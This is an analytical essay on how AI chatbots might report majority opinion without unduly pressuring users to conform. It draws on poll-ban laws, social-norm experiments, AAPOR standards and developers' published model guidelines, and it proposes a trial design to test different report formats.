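Governments have already tried withholding majority views. Italy bans the publication of election polls in the 15 days before a vote, and Spain in the last five. South Korea bans the publication of polls taken in the last six days. Other countries, such as Britain and Germany, only ban publishing exit polls, which ask people how they have just voted, before voting ends.

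Lawmakers have mainly wanted to stop polls from drawing voters to the leader or the underdog, and to stop faulty polls from appearing too late to be corrected. Either concern could apply to a chatbot. A user who asks about an election the night before voting has little time to discover that the chatbot gave a wrong figure.

Courts haven't always found these reasons sufficient. Canada banned new polls in roughly the last three days of a campaign until its Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1998. The government argued that voters needed protection from inaccurate late polls, but most of the judges thought it had shown too little evidence of harm to justify suppressing accurate polls as well. From 1977, France banned new polls in the week before a vote. Its highest civil court found the ban incompatible with freedom of expression in 2001, and parliament shortened it the following year to election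 day and the day before.

The strongest evidence that advance information affects elections comes from an unusual case. Until a reform moved their vote a day earlier, people in some French overseas territories voted after the result in mainland France was public. In *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (2015), Rebecca Morton and colleagues compared elections before and after the reform and estimated that knowing the result had lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who did vote more likely to choose the winner. But these voters were almost certain of the outcome, whereas an ordinary poll leaves plenty of doubt. The Danish and Norwegian experiments on ordinary polls found smaller effects or none.

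People also get around bans on publishing polls. In 1997 a Swiss newspaper put French polls online during the French ban, and Italian websites have published polls disguised as results from imaginary horse races. Parties and investors can still commission private polls. A ban can therefore widen the gap between people with good information and people with only rumours.

A developer's rule against stating majority views would be broader than any of these laws in that it would apply all year and to questions that nobody is about to vote on. It would also be easier to get around, since the user could look up the poll elsewhere. The laws are a fair precedent for withholding doubtful figures shortly before a vote, but they offer little support for never stating reliable ones.

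### Does silence or a question remove the problem?

If a chatbot withholds the survey, residents are still influenced by their own guesses about what their neighbours think. If they think 40% support the limit when 60% do, withholding the survey preserves opposition to the limit that rests partly on a mistake. A developer may reasonably feel less responsible for a mistake it didn't cause, but that doesn't help the residents.

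A system can also imply a majority view without stating it. If it gives six arguments for the limit and four against, readers may take the proportions as a sign of what people think. Equal space for both sides would suggest an even split, as the written summaries of lopsided threads did in the experiment by Govers and colleagues. A rule against saying "most people" wouldn't prevent this.

If a chatbot gives majority views only when users ask for them, the objection that it is steering users is much weaker. Someone who asks for a poll result has chosen to consider it and is more likely to know what they want it for. But asking doesn't make the figure less influential. The user's decision may also affect people who didn't choose to ask, as when an employee asks how many colleagues have joined a walkout.

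A user who asks a chatbot an ambiguous question, such as whether it is normal to check a partner's phone, may not be asking how many people do it.

The greatest weakness of waiting to be asked is that it helps curious people more than mistaken ones. But people often reveal a mistake in what they write. If a user says, "Nobody here wants this speed limit, so I won't bother going to the meeting," the chatbot can mention the survey without campaigning, because the user has made a factual claim and is about to act on it.

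### What developers tell their models

OpenAI publishes its rules for models in a document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to present relevant context on moral questions such as euthanasia, including laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, without taking a stance. On questions about basic human rights, models were to take a clear stance, for example that slavery is wrong. The rules therefore allowed models to report injunctive norms, and recommended this as part of the answer to most moral questions.

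OpenAI told models to give different views attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". These two criteria can conflict. If 70% of people believe a health claim that has no good evidence, the rule doesn't specify how much space the claim should get. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version from 2024, had already objected that popular opinion seemed to determine both how much attention a view got and what counted as true. Giving popular views more space also reports a majority, but in a way that readers can't check.

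The same version banned models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda, including by selective emphasis or by refusing to discuss controversial topics. The ban would rule out citing only the majorities that suit an agenda, and probably also a campaign to shift opinion by correcting selected misperceptions. It wouldn't clearly forbid a chatbot from leaving the survey out of a discussion of the speed limit, unless the omission favoured one side. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also stresses human autonomy and expresses reluctance to have the company rule broadly on morality.

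OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. The new version drops most of the detailed guidance on style but keeps objectivity as a firmer rule, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an example in which a user who has mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The recommended answer gives the views of both supporters and critics.

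The revision also makes human agency one of five core values. thezvi quotes a passage warning that a model undermines this agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model can raise facts the user may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. This seems to allow the model to tell the user about the survey before the meeting, but not to decide that the user ought to support the limit.

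Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), asks its Claude models to give balanced information on contested questions, generally not to volunteer their own opinions on divisive political issues, and to protect people's ability to reason their way to their own conclusions. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should answer plainly. Anthropic also points out that Claude talks to a very large number of people, so nudging them towards its views could affect society much more than one person doing the same.

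These rules mainly cover a model's *own* opinions and the balance between arguments. None of the rules described here specifically addresses statements like "Most people think abortion should be legal", which is neither the model's opinion nor an argument about abortion. A model could follow the rules closely and still mention majorities often, or hardly ever. A separate rule would be useful because reporting a majority view can influence people in the ways that the model's own opinion would, while sounding like a neutral fact.

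### Facts, conduct, policy and morals

A single policy for all four kinds of question would work badly. If someone asks whether a vaccine is safe, the trials matter and what most people believe is nearly irrelevant. The chatbot should give the evidence and leave out public opinion unless the user asks about it. Expert consensus is an exception because it is evidence about the vaccine's safety.

By contrast, a chatbot can reasonably volunteer what most people do when people need to coordinate their conduct. If a visitor asks about tipping in a restaurant, an answer that leaves out what most customers do would be useless. Work by Bicchieri and Dimant gives good reason to be more careful with harmful or secret conduct, such as padding expenses. A user who asks how common such conduct is should get the figure, preferably together with what people think of it if both are known, but one who asks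 for advice doesn't need to hear first that most people do it.

Majority opinion is relevant to only some policy questions. The survey is good evidence of whether the speed limit would win a local vote, and it may matter to whether the council should impose it, but it is not evidence of whether the limit would prevent accidents. A chatbot that knows what the user is trying to decide can mention the survey for the first two questions and leave it out for the third.

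AI systems should be most reluctant to state majority views on moral questions, because popularity is weakest as evidence there and people readily mistake it for approval. But someone who asks how many others share their view of euthanasia is asking a factual question and should get a sourced answer. If they ask whether euthanasia is wrong, the chatbot should give the arguments first and need not add what most people think.

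Under this approach, an AI system gives a figure whenever someone asks for one and a good source exists, and volunteers one when the user's decision depends on it or rests on a mistaken belief about others. This rules out withholding majority views in all cases. It also rules out campaigns in which a developer chooses which misperceptions to correct based on how it expects the corrections to change behaviour, at least until there is better evidence that such corrections help. If experiments showed that people follow majorities much more readily when an AI reports them, the case for volunteering figures on moral and political questions would be weaker, but a resident who asked for the survey result would still be entitled to it.

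## How can a majority view be reported with less pressure to conform?

A chatbot that has a town's survey result can report it in many ways, from "most people here want the limit" to a chart of every answer. Clearer reports can be more persuasive, so the clearest version may not be the one that puts the least pressure on people to agree.

### One number, four numbers and twenty-five

In *Combining refutations and social norms increases belief change*, Ecker, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran three experiments, without AI, to test whether people would believe a false or doubtful claim less after learning what their peers thought of it. The claims suited the participants' own worldview. For comparison, the researchers used refutations, which argue directly against a claim.

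In the first experiment, a single number for the peers' opinion reduced belief, but less than a refutation did. In the second, the researchers described the spread of opinion in words, using four values, which reduced belief very little. In the third, a graph with 25 values reduced belief as much as a refutation, and the two together reduced it most.

The graph of peers' opinion and the refutation had similar effects, even though the graph gave no reasons to reject a claim. That was useful here because the peers' opinion went against doubtful claims. If most peers had believed a false claim, the same kind of graph could presumably have spread it.

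The experiments don't support the hope that people will feel less pressure to conform if they see the whole distribution. But they don't prove that more numbers are more persuasive either, because one experiment gave four values in words and another showed 25 in a picture.

The aim is for users to learn what others think and to change their own view only as much as that justifies. Making reports less clear would be a poor solution, since users would then learn less about what others think. Oktar and Lombrozo, in *How aggregated opinions shape beliefs*, a review of research on polls, ratings and similar summaries, explain why disagreement can be a reason to change your view. If you finish an essay exam and then learn that someone drugged you beforehand, you have no new evidence about the subject of your essay, but you should be less sure that you got it right. Disagreement from other people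 should lower your confidence in a similar way, by an amount that depends on how many they are, how reliable they are and whether they judged independently.

People often don't respond to disagreement at all. Oktar and Lombrozo describe a study in which participants learned how many people disagreed with them on 96 controversies, which was usually more than they had assumed. About 85% said they hadn't questioned their views, but only about 75% left their beliefs unchanged, so at least one in ten changed a belief without, by their own account, questioning it. Some of these changes may just reflect people answering slightly differently the second time. The rest are the kind of influence that a careful report should avoid.

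### From "most" to 60%

The simplest improvement is to replace "most" with a percentage. "Most residents" could mean 51% or 99%. Suppose readers take it to mean about 75%. If the true figure is 60%, giving the percentage lowers their estimate of support by 15 points. At the slope from the American poll experiment, their own support would then rise by about 2 points less than if they had read "most". If the true figure is 90%, giving the percentage would make their support rise by about 2 points more.

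Giving a percentage instead of saying "most" should therefore reduce the pressure to conform when the majority is narrow and increase it when the majority is large. No experiment seems to have compared the two directly. Percentages did make people conform more in the experiment by Govers and colleagues, but that experiment compared them with comments that had no tally.

The choice of statistic can matter too. *(Mis)estimation of the modal number of desired sexual partners* describes a study in which people learned either the average number of partners earlier participants wanted or the most common number. Men who learned the most common number reported wanting fewer partners themselves. The researchers found no such effect from the average, and no effect on women from either figure. A few high answers can raise an average a lot. If nine people say 1 and one says 41, the average is 5, though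 nobody's answer was close to that. The most common answer is closer to what people usually mean by "most people".

The full distribution can also show how strongly people hold their views, which a single percentage leaves out. Suppose the 60% who support the speed limit consist of 45% who support it somewhat and 15% who support it strongly, while 30% oppose it strongly and 10% somewhat. Strong opponents then outnumber strong supporters by two to one. The graph in the third experiment by Ecker and colleagues was persuasive. A graph of a town this divided might make the majority less persuasive, but nobody seems to have tested this.

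Reporting the minority's reasons along with the majority view gives users something to consider besides popularity. The answer should also say how many people gave those reasons, or it may make lopsided opinion look evenly split. Reasons can themselves persuade people, so a chatbot that picks the best argument on one side and the worst on the other would do more harm than one that gave only the percentage.

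### Whose opinion, and when?

Pollsters already have rules about what to publish with a result. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices*, which the American Association for Public Opinion Research updated in June 2026, requires researchers to name who paid for the research and who conducted it. They must also report the exact wording of the questions, the population, the dates, the number of people who answered, how they found those people, and a general statement of the study's limitations.

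The rules are for researchers, not chatbots, but they also require researchers to describe other people's work accurately when they cite it. A chatbot that quotes a survey is doing much the same thing. It can't fit all of this into a sentence, but it can usually fit the population, date, question and source, and it can link to the rest.

These details often change what a result means. A figure such as "60% support the limit" could come from a random sample of residents or from an online poll that a cycling club shared with its members. AAPOR forbids researchers to give a margin of error for volunteer samples unless they explain in detail how they calculated it. A chatbot should follow the same rule, because "plus or minus 3 points" makes a weak survey look scientific.

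The code also covers research on written material such as social media posts. Researchers must give the source and dates of the posts and disclose whether AI helped select or analyse them. Under this standard, "residents say the limit is a cash grab" might become "in an AI summary of 212 comments on the local paper's website in March, the most common complaint was that the limit is a cash grab".

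Details about a survey's sample and margin of error won't necessarily make a report less persuasive. According to Oktar and Lombrozo, people who know what representative sampling is tend to draw stronger conclusions from representative samples. In some areas, such as predictions about sport, people seem to find claims more persuasive when they come with a measure of uncertainty. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on a margin of error to reduce the pressure to conform. The details are still worth including, since a good survey deserves more trust than a bad one.

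*Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a message's effect can depend on who is known to have seen the statistic in it. A resident who reads a poll on the front page of the local paper knows that the neighbours have probably read it too, and may expect them to act on it. A chatbot's answer is private, so it should create less of this expectation. But it may also do less to correct pluralistic ignorance in a group, because nobody knows whether the others have seen the correct figure.

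### Before the user sees the figure

A chatbot could ask for the user's own view before giving the majority's. The user would then have to think about the speed limit first, and might notice if the figure changed their mind. However, participants in the American poll experiment gave their views before they saw any percentages, and the percentages still influenced them. Since everyone answered first, the experiment can't show whether answering first reduced the effect, and there seems to be no direct test of that.

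Asking users for their own opinion first also has drawbacks. Many users just want the number. Some might defend their first answer even when the majority's view is a good reason to reconsider it. A chatbot that has been told the user's opinion may also adjust its estimate to fit, as the models tested by Choi and colleagues seemed to do with their characters' choices. To prevent this, the chatbot could look up the figure before it asks.

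When a system summarises comments or reviews, it can show some of them before the summary. In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, summaries had much less influence when they came after the reviews. But a few comments give a poor idea of the totals. If 60% of commenters support the limit and a site shows four comments at random, supporters will be a majority of those four only 48% of the time. The site should therefore still give the count, but after the comments.

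A chatbot can also add that popularity doesn't settle the question. Oktar and Lombrozo note that people may discount others' opinions when they see an issue as subjective, so a reminder that a question is about values might help. But people learn to skip standard warnings, so the reminder might have no effect. A specific sentence is probably better, such as "The survey doesn't show whether the limit would prevent accidents." For customs, such as which side of an escalator to stand on, the warning would be wrong, because what most people do does settle the question.

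### When no survey exists

If nobody has surveyed the town, the chatbot should tell the user that. It can add the nearest real result, such as a national survey on speed limits, as long as it doesn't present this as the town's opinion. The main objection is that users will fall back on their own guesses, which may be worse than the chatbot's. For that reason, the chatbot could give an estimate when a user asks for one, provided it clearly labels the estimate as its own guess and not a poll result.

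AAPOR's code states that simulated respondents aren't participants and that people shouldn't use words like "poll" and "survey" for data created by AI. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report AAPOR commissioned, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) avoid the term "synthetic samples" because nobody has been sampled. They want researchers who use AI to disclose what it did, how people checked its work and how many people answered. In a study of simulated residents, that last number would be zero, which is hard to misunderstand.

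A large number of simulated respondents can make a poll look more accurate than it is. The poll-tracking website 50+1 excludes "synthetic polls" partly because 50,000 simulated people provide no more information about the public than 500. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 4.4 points for 500 people and 0.4 for 50,000, but if the model is off by 15 points, simulating more people won't correct that error.

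Rothschild and colleagues also expect simulated answers to be less accurate for groups that are expensive to survey, though this could change as methods improve. The polling company Gallup has built AI agents from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel and is comparing their answers with real survey results. Gallup plans to use the agents more widely only if they prove accurate and fit for purpose, and if it can be open about how it produced the data.

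### "A growing number of people"

Some reports describe a trend instead of a majority. Psychologists call a message about changing behaviour, such as "30% of people have cut down on meat", a *dynamic norm* message, as opposed to a *static* one, which describes what people do now. Sparkman and Walton (2017), in *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative*, tested dynamic messages in five experiments, none of which involved AI. Four of the experiments were about meat, which most Americans eat a lot of. The dynamic messages made people more interested in eating less meat, and in a café they doubled the number of meatless orders.

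Readers who ordered a meatless meal went against the majority partly because they expected people to eat less meat in future and adjusted in advance. *How social norms are often a barrier to addressing climate change* describes this as conforming to the change, even when it goes against the current norm. A trend may also suggest that people can break a habit. APS's *Focusing on Changing Norms Can Spur Eco-Friendly Behavior* gives the example of a smoker, who learns more from hearing how many smokers are giving up than from hearing that most people don't smoke.

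A trend message can therefore push people towards a view that most people reject, and can help that view become the norm. In Neuroscience News' *Changing Behaviors May Be Easier When People See Norms Changing*, Sparkman explains that people who learn of a change may expect different norms in future, and that if they change too, those norms start to become real.

Later results have been mixed. *Shifting norms, static behaviour* describes a study by Macdonald and colleagues in which two trend messages, one about reducing meat and one about giving it up, both lowered the amount people reported eating five weeks later. In a later study by Sparkman and colleagues, only the message about reducing meat worked, over five months. When they repeated the study with a representative sample of Americans, neither message worked. The earlier sample was generally younger, more liberal and more educated,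 so trends may persuade only some groups.

"A growing number of people" is true if support rises from 2% to 3%, and in a growing population it can be true even if the percentage falls. A chatbot should instead give two dated figures from the same question. "Support for closing the high street to cars rose from 9% in 2022 to 14% in 2026" reports the trend and also lets the user see that 86% don't support the closure. When support is near 50%, the change between two random surveys of 1,000 people each has to be more than about 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

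### Rewriting an answer about tipping

Suppose an American is about to pay for a restaurant meal and asks a chatbot whether tipping is outdated. A poor answer would be:

> Most people think tipping is outdated.

A more careful answer might be the following, in which the polling company, the survey and all the figures are invented for illustration:

> In a March 2026 survey of 1,200 randomly chosen US adults by Example Research, 58% agreed that "tipping in restaurants is outdated", 30% disagreed and 12% weren't sure. But 81% had tipped the last time they ate in a restaurant. The most common reason given for calling tipping outdated was that restaurants should pay their staff properly (35% of all respondents), and the most common for defending it was that it rewards good service (20%). The survey doesn't show whether tipping is a good system, but your server will probably expect a tip tonight.

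The percentages replace "most", which the user could easily have taken to mean nearly everyone. The user also learns who answered, when, and what the question was. The quoted wording matters because people who call a custom "outdated" may still follow it.

The 81% figure makes the biggest difference. The poor answer could easily lead someone to leave no tip, assuming most people would do the same. But if 58% call tipping outdated and 81% tipped, at least 39% did both. So at least two thirds of the people who called it outdated had tipped anyway.

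The reasons let the user think about the system itself, and the figures beside them show how common each one was. The last sentence separates whether tipping is a good system from what the server expects.

The careful answer doesn't ask for the user's view first, since someone with a bill on the table probably wants a quick reply. It is still rather long, and a shorter version could keep only the 58%, the 81%, the date and the population. If the chatbot had no survey, it could leave out the claim about most people and explain that servers in American restaurants normally expect a tip.

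### How to tell whether it worked

A good report should make the user's estimate of other people's opinion more accurate, while changing the user's own view only as much as the evidence warrants. An experiment therefore has to measure both, since one can change without the other. In *They approve but they don't act*, messages about sustainable behaviour strongly changed what participants thought others did and approved of, but didn't persuade participants overall. However, the analysis suggested that people who came to see a behaviour as more normal became more willing to do it, so correcting an estimate can still indirectly affect someone's own view.

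*Social Prevalence Is Rationally Integrated in Belief Updating* provides a useful model for a trial. Participants judged how likely dubious claims were to be true, such as that the earth is flat, and estimated how many people out of 100 believed each one. They answered both questions again after seeing how many of ten survey respondents believed the claim. In the control condition, that number roughly matched the participant's earlier estimate, so it should not have surprised them. In related experiments, reported in *Beliefs are most swayed by social prevalence under uncertainty*, Orticio, Martí and Kidd found that people believed a claim more when they came to think it was more widely held, especially if they had been unsure about it. A trial should therefore also measure how certain people are.

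The difficult part is deciding how much change the evidence warrants. For a factual question with a known answer, researchers can check whether people move closer to the truth. For a moral question, they could treat any change as unwarranted, though that is a strict standard. For a custom like tipping, people who learn that nearly everyone follows it have good reason to do the same. Researchers should decide this before they see the results.

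A basic trial would have three groups, all reading the same arguments about a speed limit from the same chatbot. One group would get no report of local opinion, another would read that "most residents support the limit", and the third would get the accurate percentage with its source. The trial should cover towns with narrow majorities and towns with large ones. The table shows, in percentage points, what to expect if people start by guessing 50%, take "most" to mean 75%, believe what they read and respond with the average slope from the American poll experiment.

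| What people read | Error in their estimate (true support 60%) | Rise in their own support | Error in their estimate (true support 90%) | Rise in their own support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 10 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| "Most residents" | 15 | 3.4 | 15 | 3.4 |
| Accurate percentage | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 5.4 |

In the town with 60% support, the vague report does worst on both measures. It leaves people with a less accurate estimate than no report would, and it influences their own views more than the accurate percentage does. In the town with 90% support, the accurate percentage gives people the most accurate estimate but also changes their own views the most, so whether it is the best report depends on how much change the researchers had decided was warranted.

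The differences between the two reports are only about 2 points. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the trial would need about 4,700 people in each type of town for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. If people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers would cut this to about 1,700.

A small trial could easily miss a change, so failing to detect one wouldn't show that a report put no pressure on people. Researchers should decide in advance how much unwarranted change they would accept, say 2 points, and call a design successful only if the results rule out anything larger. They should ask the same questions again a month later, because a wording that seems harmless at first could affect people later if they remember the number but forget where it came from. With more participants, they could add a group that sees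 a graph of the full distribution and another whose members give their own views only at the end. This would test two of the design choices that nobody has yet compared directly.
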